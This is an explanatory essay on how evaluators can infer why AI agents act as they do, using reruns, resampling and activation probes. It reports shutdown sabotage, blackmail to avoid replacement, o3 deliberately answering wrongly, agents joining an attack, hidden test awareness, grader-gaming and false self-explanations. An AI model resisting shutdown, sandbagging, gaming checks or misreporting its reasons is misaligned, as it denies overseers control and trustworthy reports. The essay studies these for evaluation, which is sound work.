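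Parts of the Hugging Face report are open to this criticism. Its most vivid passages are short quotations, such as an agent's "OH MY GOD!" on discovering the message board. Sol picked out many of the passages the investigators looked at, and OpenAI allowed METR to publish only thirty raw excerpts of reasoning. Readers could easily think the agents were excited conspirators, an impression that a random page of the transcripts wouldn't support.

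One answer to Summerfield and colleagues is to count cases instead of collecting anecdotes, as METR did in reaching its figure of 97 in 100, though that figure may contain errors. METR also reports cases that don't fit the pattern, including an agent that identified the attack as malicious and declined to take part.

Another answer is that a motive can be a useful description, without implying anything humanlike, if it predicts what the agent will do next. If an agent joined the attack to get at its own test, it should lose interest once it learns that Hugging Face has no connection to the test. One of the leading agents may have done this. It hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the software it had to break into, and sent other agents to look. They found no connection, and it then seemed to lose interest in the attack. But its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may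 just have run out of budget.

An agent's motives don't matter much when its behaviour is dangerous enough. If an agent deletes the shop's orders table, the shop has to act whatever the agent was trying to do. This is a reason to study behaviour and leave motives alone, which is close to what Summerfield and colleagues recommend.

### Do logs reveal "how and why"?

Kirgis and colleagues write that benchmarks show what an agent achieved, but "only logs reveal how and why". They are mostly right about "how". Unlike the score, a complete log can show whether an agent that fixed a bug worked out the solution or copied it from the project's history.

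They are also right that a trace can show why the model acted as it did, if "why" means the model's stated reason. In one of their examples, OpenAI's o3 model reasoned that it would be penalised for doing too well on physics questions and should therefore answer them incorrectly. Nobody could have learned this from a wrong answer alone. Kirgis and colleagues say that intent "often" appears in the reasoning text before it affects any action. That is fair, but the clue experiments show that intent can also often be missing from that text.

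The claim is too strong for causes, because they themselves advise evaluators to avoid causal claims without an experiment or something close to one. Their airline study doesn't quite follow this advice, since it attributes the agents' policy violations to persuasion by the customer. If an agent refused twice and then gave in, persuasion is the likely explanation. But an agent that had misread the policy might have paid the first time anyone asked. To find out how many violations the pressure caused, they would need to run the same conversations with customers who ask only once.

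The shop should be equally careful in its own report. It can write "The agent issued the refund without an identity check, and its reasoning mentioned only the price," which anyone can verify from the trace. "The agent thought the check was unnecessary" is a guess, and "the agent was trying to fool the grader" is a serious accusation that this trace can't support.

The shop can prevent the mistake without knowing its cause. If the scaffold blocks the refund tool until the identity check succeeds, the agent can't skip the check, whether it misread the rule, forgot it or ignored it. But an agent that is trying to satisfy the grader rather than do the task will probably skip some other step, so the shop still has good reason to find out why the agent skipped this one.

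## What evidence beyond the trace can show why?

The trace doesn't show whether the agent skipped the identity check because it misread the policy, forgot the check, or was trying to satisfy the grader. Each explanation predicts different behavior on a slightly different task, so the shop can change the task, run it many more times and see which prediction holds.

### Change one thing and run it again

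Suppose the agent skips the check in 40 of 100 trials of the kettle task. The shop adds one sentence to the policy, "Check identity before every refund, whatever the amount," and changes nothing else. In 100 new trials, the agent skips the check 10 times.

The skip rate has fallen by 30 percentage points. The standard error of the difference is √(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 100 + 0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 100) = 5.7 points. The 95% interval therefore runs from about 19 to 41 points, so chance can't plausibly explain the drop. The added sentence would have prevented roughly 30 of the 40 skips, though the shop can't tell which 30.

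This is good evidence that the agent doesn't skip the check regardless of what the policy says. A misreading fits the result best, but the other two explanations are still possible. The new sentence mentions the check a second time, so it may have worked as a reminder. If the agent was trying to satisfy the grader, it may have taken the sentence as a hint that the check is graded. The other 10 skips are also still unexplained.

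Further reruns can separate the explanations, because each change should help much more under one explanation than under the others:

| Change to the original task | If the agent misread the policy | If it forgot the check | If it aimed at the grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the old rule, word for word, just before the refund | Little change | Far fewer skips | Little change |
| Tell the agent that the grader reads every tool call | Little change | Little change | Far fewer skips |
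| Add an irrelevant sentence of the same length | Little change | Little change | Little change |

The last row is a control that adds an irrelevant sentence about delivery times. If that sentence also cuts the skips to 10, the agent is sensitive to almost any change in the prompt, and the shop has learned very little about identity checks. The shop should also alternate between the versions, so that a model update or a slow afternoon affects them all equally.

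### Did the models want to survive?

A 2025 dispute shows how far this method can go. Palisade Research, a group that studies AI risks, gave models simple maths problems. Partway through, the models saw a notice that their computer was about to shut down. According to Palisade's *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (2025), OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. Three OpenAI models still sometimes sabotaged it when the instructions said "allow yourself to be shut down".

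Many readers took this as a sign of a survival drive. Others pointed out that the models had two conflicting instructions, since a model that allowed the shutdown couldn't finish the problems. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, tested the second explanation in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity?* (2025). It built a similar environment and ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times on each of five versions:

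| Version | Complied immediately |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Told in advance to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Told that allowing it takes precedence over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and told that a newer model will replace it and it will be wiped | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the problems are finished | 100% |

The team also tested the third and fourth versions on o3 and o4-mini, with 500 runs each, and neither model tried to avoid shutdown. The team concluded that unclear instructions explained the behaviour better than a survival drive did, but it didn't rule out a survival drive.

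The team counted anything except an immediate request for the next problem as a failure, including an attempt to hand in the answers early, so the 7% doesn't mean that Gemini sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93% of runs. Palisade counted only successful sabotage, which helps explain why it had found that Gemini always complied once told to allow the shutdown.

The third version also changed two things. It ranked the instructions, and it told the model to keep requesting problems, because Gemini had sometimes stopped altogether, believing this was how to accept a shutdown. The second change may account for some of the rise from 84% to 100%.

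Palisade had meanwhile tried its own clearer wordings, which reduced resistance but didn't eliminate it. Codex-mini still prevented shutdown in 47% of runs when told to allow it "even if you have not completed the task". Palisade also found that resistance rose substantially in every model it tested when the prompt said the model would never run again. That looks like evidence for a survival drive, although Palisade thought the models had probably recognised the situation as fictional.

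The two teams' results on threats are compatible. DeepMind added its threat only to instructions that already produced perfect compliance, where a weak preference for survival might not show up. Palisade added its threat to a prompt that left more room for such a preference to appear. DeepMind's team accepts that a mild preference could exist and says its environment is too noisy to measure it. Palisade's clearer prompts also worked less well than DeepMind's when the DeepMind team ran them in that environment.

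Later work has mostly supported the view that instructions strongly affect whether models resist shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a newer study of thirteen models in which o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply cut this to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. The strongest wording, which put shutdown above "literally any other instruction", cut Grok 4's rate to 2%. BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited* reports a one-week replication in which o4-mini resisted in about 15 of 100 runs with Palisade's prompt and in none of 100 with prompts modelled on DeepMind's. With only 100 runs, the true rate with the DeepMind-style prompts could still be as high as about 3%.

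These experiments are strong evidence against a survival drive that overrides clear instructions in these models, but they don't show why the models resisted when the instructions were less clear. In 89% of the warned runs in which Gemini failed to comply, its reasoning text mentioned the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle. A reader of Palisade's post proposed that the models behave as though a hidden grader will reward them for finishing the problems. Clearer instructions should reduce resistance under either explanation, so the drop in resistance doesn't show which is right.

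People also disagree about how much the answer matters. In the comments on DeepMind's post, one critic argued that resisting shutdown to finish a task is the behaviour to worry about, because staying on helps with almost any task. On this view, a clear instruction outweighs that reasoning without removing it. One of the researchers replied that a goal developers can override with a sentence is much less dangerous than one a model carries from task to task. More reruns of the maths problems won't resolve that disagreement. Palisade said in its own comments that it didn't consider a survival drive a good explanation of what it had seen.

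### What did the change actually change?

Changing a prompt nearly always changes more than one thing. In *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Singh, Kroiz and colleagues studied an agent that had to improve a company's email to investors. The company's files showed that its main client used the product to monitor ethnic minorities in Myanmar. The model, Kimi K2.5, disclosed concerns about this to the investors in 65% of runs.

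When the researchers removed the ethical content from the files, the disclosure rate fell to 35%, so ethics seemed to be the largest single motive. But the agent disclosed the problem in 88% of runs when the email went to the board and 29% when it went to a reporter, which suggests that the recipient's financial stake mattered too. The rate fell to about 3% only when the researchers removed several possible motives together.

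Moving the story from Myanmar to Sweden made no difference at first, but it lowered the rate noticeably once the researchers had removed several stronger motives. So an evaluator who tests one change at a time and sees no effect can't conclude that the feature never matters. In the shop's case, forgetting might cause some of the 10 skips that remain after the wording is clear, even if a reminder had little effect under the old wording.

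*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study from UK AISI, tested 23 models in 11 simulated workplaces, such as one where the model can hide a message that recommends replacing it. The study randomly varied 12 features of each workplace at once and collected over 600,000 samples. Six features, such as a threat to replace the model, were strategic, meaning they affected whether misbehaviour would serve the model's goals. The other six included the date and the amount of irrelevant text.

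The two groups of features explained the models' behaviour about equally well. If misbehaviour were mostly a calculated pursuit of goals, the strategic features would probably matter more. More capable models did tend to react more strongly to a conflict between their goals and people's, but this varied a lot between models.

Järviniemi and colleagues measure each effect as an *odds ratio*, which makes it easier to compare common and rare behaviours. The odds for the shop's agent fell from 40:60 to 10:90, a ratio of 6. A fall in another agent's skip rate from 4% to 0.7% would give about the same ratio, although the drop is only 3.3 percentage points.

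Järviniemi and colleagues also warn that adjusting an environment until the agent misbehaves can distort later tests of why it misbehaves. They had to make such adjustments because their first environments produced almost no misbehaviour. Suppose the shop tries fifty versions of the customer's message and keeps the one that makes the agent skip the check most often. Nearly any change to that message will reduce the skips, because the shop picked it for being unusually effective. If the change happens to remove an impatient phrase, the shop may wrongly blame the customer's impatience. The researchers reduced this risk by judging each adjustment on random combinations of features instead of the combination most likely to cause misbehaviour.

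### Starting again from the middle

Reruns from the beginning show what affects the task in general. To learn whether a specific step mattered in one trace, an evaluator can use *resampling*, which means cutting the trace at that step and letting the model continue from there many times.

In the failed refund trial, the agent wrote, "The kettle cost $80, which is within the limit, so I can refund it," and then paid the refund. To test whether that sentence led to the mistake, the shop can restore the database and the conversation to the moment before it and run the agent 100 times, then run it another 100 times with the sentence kept. Suppose the agent skips the check in 45 of the first 100 runs and 95 of the second. Then the sentence, or something that follows from writing it, made the mistake much more likely. If the agent instead skips the check in 94 of the first 100 runs, something earlier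 had already made the mistake very likely, and the sentence made little difference.

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to a well-known blackmail test. In the test, a model reads company emails and learns that a supervisor plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models threaten to expose the affair. Their reasoning text often includes sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which look like a confession of motive.

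The researchers collected 20 traces that ended in blackmail from each of four open-weight models. For every sentence in the reasoning text, they had the model continue 100 times from just before that sentence. They then compared outcomes when the model wrote something similar to the original sentence with outcomes when it wrote something different.

A model that doesn't write a sentence in one place may express the same idea a few lines later. The researchers therefore kept resampling until the idea no longer appeared in the rest of the trace, and counted the attempts. Sentences about self-preservation were the easiest to remove in all four models, taking one to four attempts.

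Removing the self-preservation sentences also made almost no difference to what the models did. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the outcomes with and without them, which is zero when the two sets are identical, was about 0.001 to 0.003. With only two equally likely outcomes, 0.003 would correspond to a shift of about 4 percentage points. Sentences in which the model planned the blackmail had larger effects. Macar and colleagues conclude that the self-preservation sentences are probably rationalisations.

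That conclusion is sound for the sentences about survival but less certain for the motive. The emails still told the model that it faced shutdown, and that threat could have influenced it even if it wrote nothing about survival. Testing the motive would require removing the threat from the emails and rerunning the whole task.

Researchers can also edit the reasoning text by hand, for example by inserting a sentence that expresses doubt about the plan. Macar and colleagues found that handwritten sentences and sentences from other models had almost no effect. When they resampled until the model itself produced a sentence with the same meaning, the effects were much larger, and some insertions eliminated blackmail. Models often ignore or quickly overwrite text that doesn't fit what they were writing, so an edit that has no effect is weak evidence that the idea didn't matter.

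The same study helps to explain the clue experiments, in which a hint changes a model's answer without appearing in its reasoning. The researchers gave a model increasingly long portions of reasoning it had written with a hint, but withheld the hint itself. Across 40 questions, the model gave the hinted answer more often as it received more of the text, usually with no sudden jump at any one sentence. The hint had influenced many small choices along the way, so there was usually no single sentence where the reasoning went wrong. For example, the models wrote "Wait", which often precedes a change of mind, 30% less often when they had seen a hint.

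Resampling is especially useful for rare failures. If the agent empties a customer's account once in 10,000 trials, the shop would need about 30,000 new trials for a 95% chance of seeing it again. Resampling from a point shortly before the failure may reproduce it far more often, but this requires a complete record of that point and access to the same model. METR's investigators had no access to the main model behind the Hugging Face attack.

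### Does the model know that it's a test?

Evidence can also come from inside the model. As a language model reads and writes, it computes long lists of numbers called *activations*. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect a particular pattern in them. They can also strengthen or suppress a pattern and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

Looking beyond the trace might be worth the effort because of *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested. An agent that checks identity only when it suspects a test would get a perfect score in the shop evaluation and then pay fraudsters after deployment. If it never mentions its suspicion, its trace looks the same as an honest agent's.

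In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), researchers trained probes on six models to tell test prompts from ordinary ones. The best probe for each model scored above 0.7, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. Yet a judge found no sign of awareness in more than 93.9% of the text samples from the same models. The models' activations carry some information about whether a prompt is a test, but that doesn't show the models use it. A probe might respond to the tidy style of test questions.

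A more ambitious tool from Anthropic translates activations into ordinary sentences, and is trained so that the original activations can be reconstructed from those sentences. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* reports signs that Claude was aware of being tested in 16% of cases in a test for destructive actions while coding, although Claude never mentioned it. The figure was 26% of problems on SWE-bench Verified and under 1% in real conversations, which suggests that the tool doesn't detect test awareness indiscriminately. Real coding work would be a fairer comparison, since chat differs from these tests in many other ways. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* adds that the awareness measured by the tool exceeded 5% in 10 of 16 evaluations, while stated awareness stayed near zero in most of them.

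The internal measure also misses cases. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives these figures for individual turns in Anthropic's behavioural tests:

| | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| Internal signs of awareness only | 6.5% |
| Stated awareness only | 0.8% |
| Both | 0.3% |
| Unclear internal signs | 9.4% |
| Neither | 83.0% |

The model mentioned a test in about 1.1% of turns, and the internal measure detected awareness of testing in only about a quarter of those. Adding the two counts gives a better estimate than either alone, but both could still miss some awareness.

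Developers' reports from 2025 relied more on what models said. The system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, describes many cases where the model clearly stated its awareness of being tested, in tests of blackmail and other extreme behaviour. Anthropic assumed that the model was also aware when it didn't say so, and chose not to report the full results. We can't conclude that models shifted from stated awareness in 2025 to silent awareness in 2026, because the models, tests and measuring tools all differ.

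Test awareness matters for a score only if it changes behaviour, and the evidence that it does is mixed. Singh and colleagues found nearly identical rates of disclosure in runs where Kimi K2.5 mentioned a possible test and runs where it didn't. The Decoder describes a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which removing test awareness from models' reasoning text led to more covert rule-breaking. Anthropic reported hints of awareness in Claude Opus 4.8, with only modest effects on behaviour.

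The most direct check is to suppress the internal pattern and repeat the test. Anthropic has done this for several models, starting with Claude Sonnet 4.5 (*Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, 2025). If an agent starts skipping the identity check once the pattern is suppressed, its earlier good behaviour may have depended on recognising the test. Suppression can also damage other abilities, so researchers should compare the results with those from suppressing an unrelated pattern by the same amount.

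Reading activations gives much weaker evidence of a cause than altering them does. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 predict whether particular changes to a prompt would alter another model's behaviour, and checked the predictions by running each version of the prompt 30 times. Claude predicted no better with any of three tools that read activations, including one like Anthropic's translator, than with the transcript alone. The tools' output usually described both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never identified one as the cause of the other.

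Most of the behaviours in that study were simple, such as a coding mistake, and the tools may help more with deception. But the researchers, three of whom work at Anthropic, say causal claims based on these tools should count only as suggestive. Anthropic uses such tools in its system cards, so it had no obvious reason to want this result.

### Asking the model, and who can do better

The easiest way to investigate the skipped check is to ask the agent why it skipped it. The answer is another self-report, though, and the model may write it without access to what caused the original action.

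Palisade asked its models to explain themselves after the shutdown test. Many admitted the sabotage and said they had needed to finish the task. Others claimed that their instructions had told them to override the shutdown, when the instructions had said the opposite. Some wrote, more plausibly, that the permission to shut down had come from the user and that the developer's instructions took priority. In a controlled rerun, Palisade moved the permission into the developer's instructions. The models resisted more often, which contradicted the reason they had given.

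Self-reports and reasoning text are still useful for deciding what to test. DeepMind's team suspected conflicting instructions because Gemini kept writing that it had to complete its main task. *Model Incrimination* (2026), a later paper based on the investor email investigation and similar cases, recommends reading the reasoning text for possible motives, then testing them by changing the environment. Nobody knows the true motive, so the paper relies on agreement between independent experiments.

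How much of this an evaluator can do depends on their access to the model. The shop can rerun its tasks with any model it can pay for, but it can't resample from the middle of Claude's hidden reasoning, which comes back encrypted. It also can't read or alter the activations of a model that runs on someone else's computers. Singh and colleagues used open-weight models partly for this reason, but what they learned about Kimi K2.5 may not hold for the model in the shop's agent. For closed models, outsiders depend on the developer to run these experiments or give them the access to do so.

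Training may eventually make a model's explanations of its own behaviour more useful. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models to predict whether a change to the prompt would alter their behaviour. Both became much better at identifying when a hint had determined their answer, although the training had included no hints. The shop could ask such a model whether clearer wording would have prevented the skipped check, then run the task 100 times with the new wording to test the prediction.
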